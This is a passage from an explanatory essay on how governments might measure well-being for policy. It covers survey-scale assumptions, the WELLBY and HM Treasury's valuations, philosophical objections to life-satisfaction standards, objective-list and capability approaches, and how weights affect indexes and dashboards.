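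Similarly, in the bell-curve example, the change to *e* to the power *x* distorts the scale very strongly, making each step up worth 2.7 times as much as the one below it. But if group 1's mean had been only 0.02 higher than group 2's, steps that grew by about 10 per cent would have reversed the ranking. Bond and Lang's argument is therefore a serious threat to findings of small differences between groups with unequal spreads, but less of a threat to findings of large ones. They are right that the survey answers alone can't rule out even the extreme cases, so a researcher who dismisses those cases is relying on a judgement about how people use numbers.

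An older reply is that the assumption hardly matters in practice. In an influential 2004 study, Paul Frijters and Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that researchers reached much the same conclusions whether they treated the answers as evenly spaced quantities or only as a ranking. But Fabian et al. (2024) show that the two methods can agree because they assume nearly the same thing. The ordered probit, a standard method for ranked answers, assumes that true satisfaction follows a bell curve. If the reported answers also follow a bell curve, this assumption implies that people use the scale evenly.

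The problem is less serious for officials who want to learn people's trade-offs. Suppose Tom's answer is some stretched version, *g*, of his true satisfaction *U*, which depends on his health *h* and income *y*. Then

$$\frac{\partial g(U)/\partial h}{\partial g(U)/\partial y} = \frac{g'(U)\,\partial U/\partial h}{g'(U)\,\partial U/\partial y} = \frac{\partial U/\partial h}{\partial U/\partial y}$$

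The stretching cancels out for one person, or for people who share a standard. Adler similarly notes that putting a money value on a good requires only the order of people's answers. But if one equation combines Tom, who mostly answers near the top of the scale, with Rosa, who mostly answers near the bottom, stretching the top gives Tom's trade-offs more influence on the result. So if researchers first sort people by their standards, a satisfaction survey could in principle be better evidence of what people care about than of which group is happier.

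### Calibrating the scale

People may also use the same scale differently. Rosa might never answer below 5 because she thinks a lower score sounds ungrateful, while Tom reserves 9 and 10 for a perfect life. One remedy is to describe an imaginary person's life and ask everyone to score it. If Tom gives that life a 4 and Rosa gives it a 6, researchers can treat the two-point gap as a difference in how they use the scale, and adjust the scores Tom and Rosa give their own lives.

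This works only if Tom and Rosa see the imaginary life the same way and would differ only in the number they give it. If the person described has an undemanding job and plenty of leisure, Tom may give the life a 4 because he thinks it is a rather poor one. The researchers' correction would then remove the disagreement they should be trying to discover. The more a description includes about what matters in life, the more the ratings depend on people's standards.

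Researchers can avoid this by asking people to rate something their values don't affect, such as the darkness of a grey square or the length of a line. If Tom avoids the extremes when he rates squares, that looks like a habit with numbers. But people may use a scale of darkness differently from a scale of satisfaction. Rosa's reluctance to sound ungrateful, for example, wouldn't affect how she rates a square. Calibration is therefore most convincing for general habits, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, and least convincing for habits tied to how people think they should feel about their lives.

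Another approach is to ask people how they chose their number. This can show that Tom was comparing himself with his old teacher while Rosa was comparing this year with last year, which no rating of a square would reveal. But it takes far longer than a survey question, and people don't always know why they chose a 7.

### Separating what is good for me from what is right

Haybron and Tiberius want policy to promote only people's personal welfare values, so officials need to separate those values from people's moral commitments. Benjamin and colleagues' weights mix the two. Being a good, moral person came fourth in personal choices, but a respondent could value it as part of a good life or accept it as a duty that makes life harder. The aspect with the largest weight, the well-being of "you and your family", combines the respondent's own good with other people's.

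Asking about personal decisions instead of policies doesn't seem to keep moral concerns out of people's answers. The weights in the two settings were similar, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 108 aspects that appeared in both. But one aspect, making a difference and contributing to other people's well-being, ranked 18th for the respondent's own life and 4th for everyone's. People seem to give some moral concerns more weight when they vote.

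Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers could instead ask which option would leave people more satisfied with their lives. This would filter out duties that people expect to bring them no satisfaction. But the researchers would then be assuming that satisfaction is what makes a life good for someone, which Tom and Miriam may both deny. A more open question is "Which would be better for you, leaving aside what you think is right?" Korva, the student who gives up meat, could answer it easily, because she knows that her decision is right and that she loses something by it. People who have never distinguished what is good for them from what is right would have to do so on the spot.

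Benjamin and colleagues propose a method for avoiding double counting when two survey questions overlap, and it might also get round this problem. Suppose officials find out how much health Tom would give up for an increase in his own well-being, how much for becoming a better person, and how much for both together. If he sees being a good person as part of his own well-being, the combination should be worth less to him than the sum of the two, because the two gains overlap. If he sees it as a separate matter of duty, the combination should be worth the full sum. Officials could then tell which view he holds without asking him to define well-being.

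The method depends on how he reads the question. When "your own well-being" appears next to "being a better person", he may take the first to exclude the second, and his answers will not show the overlap between them. Benjamin and colleagues recognise this difficulty and say researchers would need to develop and test the instructions. The comparison also requires people to weigh their moral values against other goods. Miriam may refuse to give up her Sabbath for any improvement in her health, or to say how much health she would sacrifice for it. Officials would then know that observance comes first for her, but not whether she regards it as part of her own good.

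## Using subjective well-being as the public standard

A government that can't work out each citizen's standard of well-being from surveys could instead judge policies by whether they raise people's survey ratings of their own lives. Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Happy Choice* that governments should do this. Their co-author Richard Layard is a British economist and a leading advocate of happiness as the goal of public policy.

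### The case for life satisfaction

Somebody has to judge whether Tom's life is going well, and Tom seems a better choice than a minister. The usual survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", lets him consider his craft and Miriam consider her faith. Officials don't need a theory of the good, because respondents apply their own. In a passage that Plant quotes from an earlier book, Layard and his co-authors call the measure "democratic" for this reason. Frijters and colleagues add that it "takes individuals seriously as political agents".

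Everyone also answers on the same scale, so a minister choosing between a clinic, a school and a park can ask how much each would add to people's satisfaction. She can compare Rosa's gain with Tom's loss without needing a reference level of health or a set of imaginary lotteries.

All of this depends on the answers not being mostly noise, and Frijters and colleagues give several reasons to think they aren't. Only about 1 per cent of people in large British and German surveys leave the question blank. Friends, relatives and interviewers who rate someone's happiness tend to agree with that person's own rating. The answers also predict what people do later. Married people with low well-being are more likely to separate, and the people whose well-being falls furthest when they become unemployed tend to leave unemployment soonest.

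A government guided by these answers would probably change its priorities. Among British adults over 25, a few factors, including income, education, health, work and having a partner, explain 19 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction. Income accounts for only about a tenth of that 19 per cent, while health (especially mental health), work and relationships matter more. Frijters and colleagues therefore expect the easiest gains to come from mental health care and teaching emotional and relationship skills.

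Frijters and colleagues accept that measures of subjective well-being have faults. People can lie, the design of a questionnaire can change their answers, and whole numbers are too coarse to show small effects. But health officials faced similar problems with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which weights each year of life by how healthy it is. They adopted it anyway, then argued about it and improved it over decades, and Frijters and colleagues think health spending became more rational as a result.

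### What a point of satisfaction is worth

The British government already uses a unit of this kind, the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. A scheme that raises ten people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces ten WELLBYs.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for assessing government spending proposals, still uses the unit and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for its value. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update that guidance, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 document and announced no new figure.

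Officials must update the £13,000 for inflation since 2019, then multiply it by the ratio of current to 2019 real national income per head, raised to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25 per cent and real income per head by 1 per cent, for example, a WELLBY would now be worth about £16,500.

The bottom of the range comes from the value that the government already puts on a QALY. The top comes from research in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra pound matters less to people who have more. The coefficient on the logarithm is 1.96. At average earnings of £30,673, the value of one point is therefore

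$$\frac{30{,}673}{1.96} \approx 15{,}650 \text{ pounds}$$

The same formula gives about £7,650 for someone earning £15,000 and about £30,600 for someone earning £60,000. If officials used those figures, a point of satisfaction would count four times as much for the richer person. HM Treasury uses one value for everybody, which seems fairer, but that judgement doesn't come from the survey answers.

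One of the guidance's invented examples shows how the unit works. Doctors in a deprived area can refer patients to either of two programmes. Programme A costs £2,000 per person and raises satisfaction by 0.8 points at first, falling to 0.6. Programme B is a group activity that costs £550 per person and raises satisfaction by 0.7 points at first, falling to 0.5. If the larger effect lasts two months for A and three months for B, the gains over a year are

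$$A: \; 0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{12} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{10}{12} \approx 0.633 \qquad B: \; 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{12} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{9}{12} = 0.55$$

Dividing the costs by these gains, and valuing each WELLBY at £13,000, gives the following results:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | £2,000 | £550 |
| WELLBYs per person | 0.633 | 0.55 |
| Cost per WELLBY | £3,158 | £1,000 |
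| Value of the benefit per person | £8,233 | £7,150 |
| WELLBYs from a budget of £1 million | 317 | 1,000 |

Programme A does slightly more for each patient, but B produces about three times as many WELLBYs from the same budget. Both cost far less than £13,000 per WELLBY, so both would be worth funding if the government could afford them.

Officials could assess the shorter working week in the same way. Suppose it raises Rosa's satisfaction by 0.6 points and Miriam's by 1 point, and lowers Tom's by 0.6. The net gain is one WELLBY a year, worth £13,000, which already takes account of how the three feel about their lost pay. The government now has a rule for weighing Tom's loss against the other two's gains, which it lacked when it deferred to each person's standard. But the rule works only if a point means the same for all three of them, and the debate about how people use survey scales showed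 that their answers alone can't establish this.

### Satisfaction or feelings

Officials also have to decide whether to ask people how satisfied they are or record how they feel from hour to hour. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped develop, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings during each one. Hedonists have reason to prefer this method because they care about how pleasant Rosa's days are, not how she judges them.

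The choice of measure can greatly change how officials value a scheme that reduces unemployment. HM Treasury cites research finding that becoming unemployed lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of any effect of lost income. A scheme that kept 1,000 people in work for a year would therefore produce 460 WELLBYs, worth about £6 million, not counting their wages. But Frijters and colleagues report that studies using the Day Reconstruction Method have found that unemployment doesn't make people unhappy. If officials used those results, they would value the same scheme mainly for the wages.

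Frijters and colleagues count this finding against the method, along with its cost and the likelihood that people leave out embarrassing episodes. They are right to do so if people misreport their days. But if the reports are accurate, and people without work feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, a hedonist would conclude that unemployment does less harm than we thought. Someone who rejects the method because it gives the wrong answer about unemployment must already have a view about what is bad for people, and the case for life satisfaction was supposed not to depend on one.

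Frijters and colleagues point out that people who score highly on one kind of measure tend to score highly on the other, and that similar circumstances predict both. In many decisions, then, it won't matter which a government uses. When it does matter, British practice favours life satisfaction. HM Treasury writes that "wellbeing is about how people feel", but it has no standard way of putting a money value on changes in feelings. It suggests measuring feelings for brief pleasures such as a trip to the cinema, which may not affect people's satisfaction with life. Because officials can't give these pleasures a standard price, Rosa's view of a good life is at a disadvantage whenever they compare options in pounds.

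Measures of satisfaction and of preferences can also give different values for the same harm. A water company in the east of England commissioned a study of how floods affected its customers' satisfaction. HM Treasury uses the WELLBY to put the harm of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. The comparable figure from surveys of what people would pay to avoid such floods was £101,500. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between living through a flood and imagining a risk of one, but an official deciding how much to spend on sewers still has to choose a figure.

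### Can you decide that your life is going well?

A defender could reply that life satisfaction has a special claim to be the standard because it lets each person judge their own life. Plant agrees that it is special. He classes hedonism and most desire theories as objective, so he thinks only a life satisfaction theory lets you decide what makes your life go well. But he thinks the view that you do decide this, which he calls subjectivism, is false.

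Suppose Tom wants his life to go as well as possible. If his own judgement settles how well it is going, he only has to judge that it is going perfectly. He may need a reason, but the theory can't restrict which reason without taking the decision away from him. He could be completely satisfied because he has finished his apprenticeship, or because two is a prime number. Plant calls this "automaximisation", and reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case subjectivism is true.

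The philosopher L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of life satisfaction theories, adds two conditions. Your judgement must be informed, so someone who is content only because he doesn't know that his partner is unfaithful isn't doing well. It must also be your own, not the result of manipulation. These conditions are sensible, but Tom can meet both, because he knows that two is a prime number and nobody has manipulated him into caring about it.

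One might object that people can't choose their judgements like this. Tom can't look at a botched joint and decide that it is good work. But if his judgement has to respond to how his work is going, then the work, not the judgement, seems to make his life go well. Plant compares this to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether things are good because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are good. A subjectivist could answer that Tom's well-being depends on his settled standards, which he can't change at will, and not on his verdict on a given day. That view is more plausible, but it makes a survey answer only evidence of how well Tom's life meets his standards, so a government that promoted the answers for their own sake would have the wrong aim.

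Automaximisation gives governments an easy way to raise scores, because they could encourage people to rate their lives more highly instead of changing their circumstances. Some policies that change how people see their lives, such as treating depression, are clearly good, and patients ask for them. But a campaign that persuaded Tom to stop minding about his craft could raise his score as much as giving him back his Friday hours would. A satisfaction standard would count both as equally good for him, just as a preference standard might favour a campaign that made Miriam stop caring about the Sabbath.

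Haybron has raised the related worry that you can be satisfied with a life you think is going badly, because it could be worse. Plant replies that a life satisfaction theory doesn't have to use "satisfied" in this sense, since "life satisfaction" can simply mean your judgement of how well your life is going. This is a good defence of the theory but a weaker one of the surveys, which do ask people how satisfied they are.

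Plant's other objection is that subjectivism leaves out too many creatures. A dog can feel pain but presumably can't assess its life as a whole, so a subjectivist has to say that even agony doesn't make the dog worse off. The same would be true of some people with severe cognitive disabilities. A subjectivist could avoid this by saying that well-being is happiness for those who can't assess their lives and life satisfaction for those who can, but this implies that somewhere in our ancestry a parent's good was happiness and their child's was life satisfaction, although their minds barely differed. It is also hard to see why happiness would be good for the parent but not for the child.

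Governments face a practical version of this problem. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge that they would need other measures for very small children and for people who can't communicate. The main British survey leaves out everyone under 16 and adults in care homes and prisons. If officials relied on it to assess a new way of running care homes, they might learn how the residents' families felt without learning how the residents felt.

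Under Plant's argument, governments can still ask about life satisfaction and use the answers as a convenient indicator of well-being. The question takes people less than 30 seconds to answer, whereas reconstructing a day takes about 40 minutes. The answers also reflect people's own standards and probably contain useful information about well-being whichever theory of it is true. But officials who use them this way need some idea of what they indicate, and can no longer claim to do without a theory on the grounds that people's verdicts are always right.

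### Losses that nobody notices

Adler objects that people care about more than their own mental states, as the experience machine was meant to show. If a museum threw away a chair that Tom had given it and he never found out, he would lose something by his own standard but still rate his life at 7.

The objection applies to policy too. If a government secretly read everyone's letters, never used what it learned and was never caught, nobody's satisfaction would fall, so no WELLBYs would be lost. Yet most people would say that the reading wronged them, and many would say that it made their lives worse. A government that accepts weak welfarism could still forbid it because people have a right to privacy, but its measure of well-being would omit something that people care about for their own sake.

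HM Treasury recognises a similar limit. It warns in its guidance that measures of subjective well-being do not easily capture the value people place on things they don't use themselves, such as the value of knowing that something exists or of being able to pass it on to the next generation. The measures are also unlikely to pick up small changes in risk, such as a slightly safer road. Larger surveys might help detect the effect of the safer road, but if a woman wants a forest to outlive her, no survey could detect the benefit to her when it does, because she will be dead.

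### Who makes the decision

Other critics say that the approach is technocratic. Officials and researchers choose the survey question and the factors to control for, and they set the value of a WELLBY. Tom only contributes a number from 0 to 10, which is far from having a say over the working week. Advocates of a "citizen perspective" argue that experts who use people's answers to decide what is good policy are still making the decision themselves.

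The method works partly because people don't know what their answers are for. As HM Treasury explains in the Green Book, officials look for statistical relationships between people's satisfaction and their circumstances, rather than asking how much a flood or a new law has affected their satisfaction. This makes it hard for people to exaggerate to get the policy they want, which is an advantage over asking them what they would pay. But it is an odd way to treat Tom as a political agent, because he can't use his answer to object to the shorter week when he doesn't know that anyone will use it to assess the law.

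Frijters and colleagues want citizens to agree, to a reasonable extent, that their government exists to promote their combined well-being. They think a government with that agreement should judge policies by their effects on the chosen measure. Tom might accept the aim and still think that a law on his working hours needs his consent, or at least a debate.

This objection also applies to adding up market prices, since officials who do that also make decisions without consulting the people affected. In Britain, both kinds of analysis only inform ministers, whom voters can remove. Frijters and colleagues also want a less centralised system than their critics suggest, in which councils, firms and households try out their own ideas and share the results, much as botanical gardens across the British Empire gave local farmers new plants to experiment with. The charge of technocracy is therefore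 strong if a government automatically adopts whatever produces the most WELLBYs, but much weaker if it publishes the figures and lets people argue about them.

### How much satisfaction people want

If almost everyone thought of well-being as a state of mind, a government that measured it that way would be taking sides against very few people. There is some evidence that people do think of it this way. *Happiness and well-being: Is it all in your head?* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) reports a series of studies on whether people's use of terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life" depends more on someone's state of mind or on their external circumstances. State of mind mattered far more for every term tested.

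An earlier study by Haybron gave a different impression. According to Philosophy of Brains' *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, participants read about a man who thinks everything in his life is going well when everything is going catastrophically badly, and they said he was happy but did not have well-being. The two findings may be compatible, since circumstances can matter less than state of mind in most cases and still matter a great deal when someone is completely deluded. If so, people don't simply equate well-being with a state of mind.

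*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2023) reports experiments in which participants read stories about people who wronged members of another group in ways the wrongdoers' own society approved of. A large majority were much less willing to say that someone had a good life if that person had a bad character, but character made no difference to whether they called the person happy. So a government would probably get different answers if it asked people whether they had a good life instead of whether they were happy.

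Even if a clear majority held one view of well-being, that wouldn't show that a government could adopt it and stay neutral. Liberals wouldn't accept a state church just because most citizens belonged to it, and Miriam could likewise object to a standard that most of her neighbours find natural.

People also disagree about how much satisfaction is desirable. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) analysed two datasets, one of 7,167 people in 41 countries and one of 12,819 people in 49 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Participants filled in a standard life satisfaction questionnaire for themselves, then as they thought "the ideal or perfect person" would.

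In the larger set, 97 per cent of people put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15 per cent put it at the maximum. Ideals were higher in WEIRD countries. After Krys and colleagues controlled for people's actual satisfaction in each country, a country's ideal correlated with its score on a combined index of the five WEIRD characteristics at 0.50 in the smaller set and 0.43 in the larger one. Latin American countries are a useful test because their people are about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but less WEIRD. Their average ideal was significantly lower than that of north-western Europeans.

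These are correlations between countries, and asking about a perfect person gives only indirect evidence of what people want for themselves. But someone might have good reasons not to want to be as satisfied as possible. Krys and colleagues mention the Japanese value of constant self-improvement, which can conflict with being satisfied, and Islamic and Jewish traditions in which living well has more to do with following God's commands. Tom might feel that a craftsman who is completely satisfied has stopped learning. If his ideal score is 8, a policy that moves him from 8 to 9 doesn't improve his life by his own standard. Officials would still credit it with one WELLBY, the same as for moving someone else from 3 to 4.

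Krys and colleagues propose treating happiness as one part of subjective well-being, along with others such as meaning, harmony and spirituality, whose importance varies between people and cultures. That would be fairer to Miriam, but the government would lose the single scale that made life satisfaction attractive and would have to decide how much each part counts.

### A resource for almost any life

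Wren-Lewis (2014) offers a more modest defence, arguing that psychological well-being is useful for almost any plan of life, much as Rawls's primary goods are. If they became depressed, Tom would find it hard to concentrate at the bench, Miriam would find it hard to pray, and Rosa would enjoy very little. A state can therefore help all three stay psychologically well without deciding which of them has the best idea of how to live. Wren-Lewis also discusses a more direct reason for measuring happiness, which is that it tends to go together with well-being.

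The argument from usefulness avoids several of the problems above, because it doesn't require people's verdicts on their lives to be infallible or well-being to be a state of mind. It also supports a fair amount of policy, including treatment for depression and anxiety and perhaps lessons in emotional skills at school, both among the policies Frijters and colleagues most want. The case is strongest for people who are doing very badly. Between 2014 and 2016, about 1 per cent of people in the UK had poor scores on all four of the official well-being questions. Bad health, unemployment and having nobody to rely on were among the factors most consistently associated with this, and all three make it hard to pursue any plan at all.

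But the argument doesn't justify maximising life satisfaction. Tom needs enough psychological well-being to work and learn, but more satisfaction beyond that point may not help him. He could also be dissatisfied with his progress yet in excellent mental health, so a government that followed Wren-Lewis would do better to measure his mental health than his satisfaction. The argument would support limiting working hours if they were driving workers to breakdown, but it gives the government very little guidance when three healthy people are choosing between 40 hours and 36.

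## Using a list of objective goods as the public standard

Mental health, physical health, education, income, safety and friendship all help with almost any plan of life. A government could put them on a list of objective goods and judge its policies by whether people end up with more of them.

One argument for using a list is that it makes officials less likely to mistake resignation for well-being. Factory workers who have got used to abusive supervisors may say in a survey that they are satisfied, but an inspector checking for decent working conditions will find the problem. Hersch thinks this advantage is smaller than it looks, at least when governments compare large groups. He argues that adaptation can make a badly treated group seem better off than it is, but is unlikely to make it seem better off than a privileged group. He is probably right about the ranking, but budgets also depend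 on the size of the gap. If adaptation hides half the gap, a government that relies on surveys will tend to spend too little on the workers.

A list is also easier to check and to argue about. Officials can look up life expectancy or the murder rate without knowing how Rosa and Tom each use a scale from 0 to 10. If the government publishes a list that includes leisure but not skill, Tom can see what is missing and say so. He would find it much harder to challenge a standard that derives the importance of leisure from a statistical analysis of other people's satisfaction.

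### Urgent needs and strong preferences

How strongly someone wants something is not always a good guide to how much other people should do to help them get it. Scanlon (1975) argued in *Preference and urgency* that standards based only on people's preferences misjudge whose claims are urgent. He imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care about the monument at least as much as about eating, but strangers have less reason to help him build it than to help him eat, even if both would cost them the same. Scanlon allowed that the man might still have a weaker claim to help with the monument.

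Using such a list would avoid an awkward result of equivalent income, which could rank Miriam below the destitute because she lacks a free Friday afternoon. On Scanlon's view, a destitute person's claim to food can be more urgent than Miriam's claim to a free afternoon, however much the afternoon matters to her. But religious freedom may also be an urgent interest, and then someone has to decide how urgent it is.

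Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the argument to oppose cash benefits. He sees a cash transfer as the recipient's own income, like a wage, and not as aid. He argues that if building monuments is a waste of money, it is just as wasteful when rich people do it, so the government should ban it for everyone or for no one. This is a good reason to let the man spend his benefits as he likes, but it doesn't settle how much he should get. A government could base the payment on the cost of a decent diet, not the cost of a monument, and leave the spending to him.

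Scanlon was less sure why we should use an objective standard, and called the reasons "inconclusive and possibly circular". The circularity might be that we justify helping people get food by saying their need is urgent, but call it urgent because we think we owe them help. Scanlon (1996) gave a partial answer in *The Status of Well-Being*, where he argued that a justification is circular if it assumes the principle it is meant to support, but that it can rely on other moral ideas. He described Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capabilities as moral measures of this kind. They cover only the parts of a life that social institutions are responsible for, so two people can score the same even though one is much happier and more successful.

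This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the purpose of the list. A list of urgent interests helps a government work out what it owes people, not how well their lives are going. It would hardly help officials decide between 40 hours and 36, because neither Rosa's free afternoon nor Tom's time at the bench is urgent in the way food is.

### Capabilities

Sen proposed measuring what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. In one of his examples, an affluent person who is fasting may be as malnourished as someone who is starving, but only the affluent person could choose to eat. Hersch replies that this distinction hardly matters for policy, since the overwhelming majority of malnourished people have no choice. He is right about hunger, but long working hours are much more often a choice. Some people work late because they need the money, and others because they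 love the work. If officials treat every long day as a deprivation, they will misjudge the people who love their work.

A government that measures capabilities also finds disadvantages it would miss if it looked only at income. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, argues that this is essential for justice to people with disabilities, who may be able to do less than others with the same resources. But officials then have to judge which abilities matter, and strict neutrality seems to forbid that. Lowry thinks neutralists should accept such judgements here. One of their main reasons for wanting a neutral state is to protect vulnerable groups from unfair disadvantage, and in this case a public judgement about what is valuable does so better than strict neutrality would.

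Sen has declined to fix a list of capabilities. He thinks the right items depend on what the list is for, and that people should choose them through public discussion instead of having theorists settle them in advance. Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside him, proposes a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play. She objects to leaving the list open because a theory of justice has to say which freedoms matter, since some are trivial and others harmful. They disagree partly about whom to trust to write the list. If a society writes its own, a majority may leave out what a minority needs most, but a philosopher working alone could make the same mistake.

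### True lists and shared lists

A government could defend its list by claiming that the items are good for everyone. But it would have to choose between rival lists. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) points out that there are so many lists that it makes no sense to speak of "the" objective list theory. Parfit's examples of possible items include knowledge, the awareness of true beauty, and having children and being a good parent. A state that adopted a list with these items would tell contentedly childless citizens that their lives lack something.

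Tom might fare badly too. Badhwar notes in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* that Aristotle thought nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour. She defends an objective theory herself, but agrees that the state should take no stand on which conception of well-being is correct, because the question is controversial and the state is supposed to be impartial. So a person can believe that some list is true without wanting the government to use it.

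The other way to defend a list is as common ground between people with different values. Voorhoeve suggests listing goods that they all recognise as generally important to a good life. Some are specific, such as health, leisure and wealth. Others are broad enough for people to realise them in different ways, such as developing one's capacities, living as one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main endeavours. He would also include whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have.

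The standard objection is that a single list, with the same weights for everyone, can't fully respect each person's own view. Voorhoeve replies that nothing else can either, because people's values change and a preference measure has to judge some part of their lives by values they don't hold at the time. A list may therefore come as close as any measure can. This argument doesn't apply to people whose values are stable. If Tom has cared about his craft for twenty years and will for twenty more, a measure that gives his craft the weight he gives it respects his view better than a list with average weights.

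The broad items are also harder to use. "Success in one's main endeavours" covers both Tom's craft and Miriam's observance, but to find out whether Tom is succeeding, officials have to learn what his main endeavours are, which the list was meant to make unnecessary. They can easily observe leisure and wealth, but those items leave out what Tom cares about most. Scanlon describes a similar choice between an abstract idea of well-being, with a blank for each person's aims, and concrete opportunities that everyone has reason to want. He argues that choosing between them is itself a substantive moral decision.

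Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, looks for common ground between theories of well-being instead of between citizens. He calls something a marker of well-being if, on every mainstream theory, it is part of well-being, reliably produces it or reliably indicates it. He counts hedonism, life satisfaction theories, desire theories, objective list theories and theories descended from Aristotle's as mainstream. His main example of a marker is health. Many objective list theorists think health is good in itself. Hedonists don't, but they can agree that healthy people are usually happier. Desire theorists can say that most people want to be healthy and that illness gets in the way of their other aims.

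Taylor proposes nine markers, which need only work most of the time and in a variety of contexts. He is cautious because the effects of something like religion can vary. Some studies find that it tends to improve people's well-being, but membership of certain cults has done the opposite. He also requires a marker to work for individuals. National income doesn't qualify because living in a country with a large economy does little for you directly. A large economy may help to pay for your healthcare, but then your access to healthcare is the better marker.

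This gives governments a principled way to choose items, which Taylor thinks many of them lack. But theorists who agree that health is a marker may disagree about how much it matters. Suppose a man damages his back, can no longer lift anything heavy, and is soon as cheerful as before. A hedonist will count this as a small loss and many list theorists as a large one. Hedonists will also say that a list with both health and happiness on it counts the same benefit twice. Markers that only indicate well-being also make poor targets. If people whose lives are going well laugh a lot, officials can learn something by counting laughs, but they wouldn't improve anyone's life much by paying people to laugh.

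Hersch doubts that any account can guide policy without a theory of well-being, but he is more hopeful about agreement on policies themselves. He points out that liberal governments stay out of many areas of life, and that policies apply to groups. Someone's satisfaction score may be too high because they have just found a dime, but such errors tend to cancel out across thousands of people. Many philosophical disputes also arise only in invented cases. In the film *Dave*, a lookalike secretly replaces a president who has had a stroke. If the lookalike enacted exactly the policies the president would have, and nobody ever found out, philosophers could disagree about whether citizens were worse off. But governments don't have to settle this question, and real deceptions usually have other effects that every theory counts as harmful.

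Averaging across a group removes random errors, but Rosa and Tom's disagreement isn't a random error. If the country has many more people like Rosa, the average will mostly reflect her values and barely reflect Tom's. Their dispute is also realistic. Hersch accepts that some disagreement will remain, and that how much depends on the policies a government is considering. Working hours seem to be one of the harder cases, because two goods that almost everyone accepts conflict.

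### When the weights change the ranking

Agreement about what belongs on a list can leave even simple comparisons open. Suppose a government scores two towns out of 100 for health and for income, and wants to give extra help to whichever is worse off:

| Town | Health | Income | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 80 | 50 | 65 | 68 |
| Millford | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 66 |

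With equal weights, Ashby is worse off and gets the help. If health counts for 60 per cent, Millford gets it. Writing *w* for the weight on health, Ashby comes out ahead when

$$80w + 50(1-w) > 60w + 75(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{5}{9}$$

So two officials who agree on the list and on every fact about the towns will disagree about which town to help if one gives health a weight of 50 per cent and the other gives it 60 per cent.

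Equal weights are not a neutral default, because their effect depends on how statisticians build the scales. Suppose the income score is average income as a percentage of £50,000. Average income is £25,000 in Ashby and £37,500 in Millford, so their income scores are 50 and 75. If the statisticians had used £75,000 instead, the scores would be 33 and 50. With equal weights, Ashby would then score about 57 overall and Millford 55, so Millford would get the help, even though nobody's health or income had changed.

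Some rankings don't depend on the exact weights. If everyone gives health a weight of between 30 and 50 per cent, they all agree that Ashby is worse off, and officials can act on that. But when people's weights fall on both sides of five-ninths, the government has to favour some people's weights over others'. Scanlon doubts that a general theory could settle which to favour. He thinks that how much enjoyment should count against success, for example, depends on a person's goals and circumstances. If he is right, any single set of national weights will be wrong for some people.

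### National dashboards and indexes

Several governments and international bodies already use lists like these, and they handle weights in different ways. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, years of education and life expectancy, and combines them into one number. A dashboard presents each item separately and leaves users to combine them.

*Dashboard Indicators and Well-Being Public Policy*, Hersch's post on the Blog of the APA, describes two dashboards as they stood in 2019. The Better Life Index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used 24 indicators to cover eleven dimensions, such as income, community, health and safety. New Zealand adapted it into a Living Standards Framework with 60 indicators, and in May 2019 its government delivered its first budget explicitly focused on well-being. Neither dashboard ranked the dimensions by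 importance. The OECD launched its index in 2011 with an online tool that let visitors set their own weights for the dimensions and see how countries compared.

Even a dashboard contains some weights. The OECD's safety dimension combined the homicide rate with a survey question about how safe people feel. If murders fall while fear rises, whether a country's safety score improves depends on how statisticians combine the two. Anything left off the dashboard effectively gets a weight of zero.

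Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index does produce a single number. It has nine equally weighted domains, including health, time use, cultural diversity and psychological well-being, which together contain 33 indicators. For each indicator, researchers set a level that counts as enough. People are classed as happy if they reach that level on indicators that make up about two-thirds of the total weight, and having far more than enough of one good doesn't make up for lacking another. This protects people from a government that would trade their health for a little more national income, but it requires officials to decide how much is enough. The index treats more than eight hours of work a day as too much, so Tom falls short on that indicator whenever he stays late, however much he wants to stay.

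Hersch prefers dashboards to any single index. He argues that they preserve the complexity of well-being, don't force a particular conception of the good on citizens, and allow deliberation among people who disagree. But if one policy does better on income and community, and another on health and safety, someone still has to choose between them. Suppose a minister can spend the same money on raising Ashby's health score by 4 points or its income score by 5. If she chooses health and her only aim is to make people better off, she is implicitly treating a point of health as worth at least 1.25 points of income.

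So a dashboard leaves the judgement to whoever makes the decision. That can be an improvement, because voters can remove a minister more easily than they can change a formula in a statistical manual, and a minister can weigh health differently in a town with an ageing population. But a minister with 60 indicators can defend almost any decision by pointing to the ones that improved. Hersch's case for dashboards is much stronger if governments also publish the trade-offs that their decisions imply, because citizens could then deliberate about those specific trade-offs.

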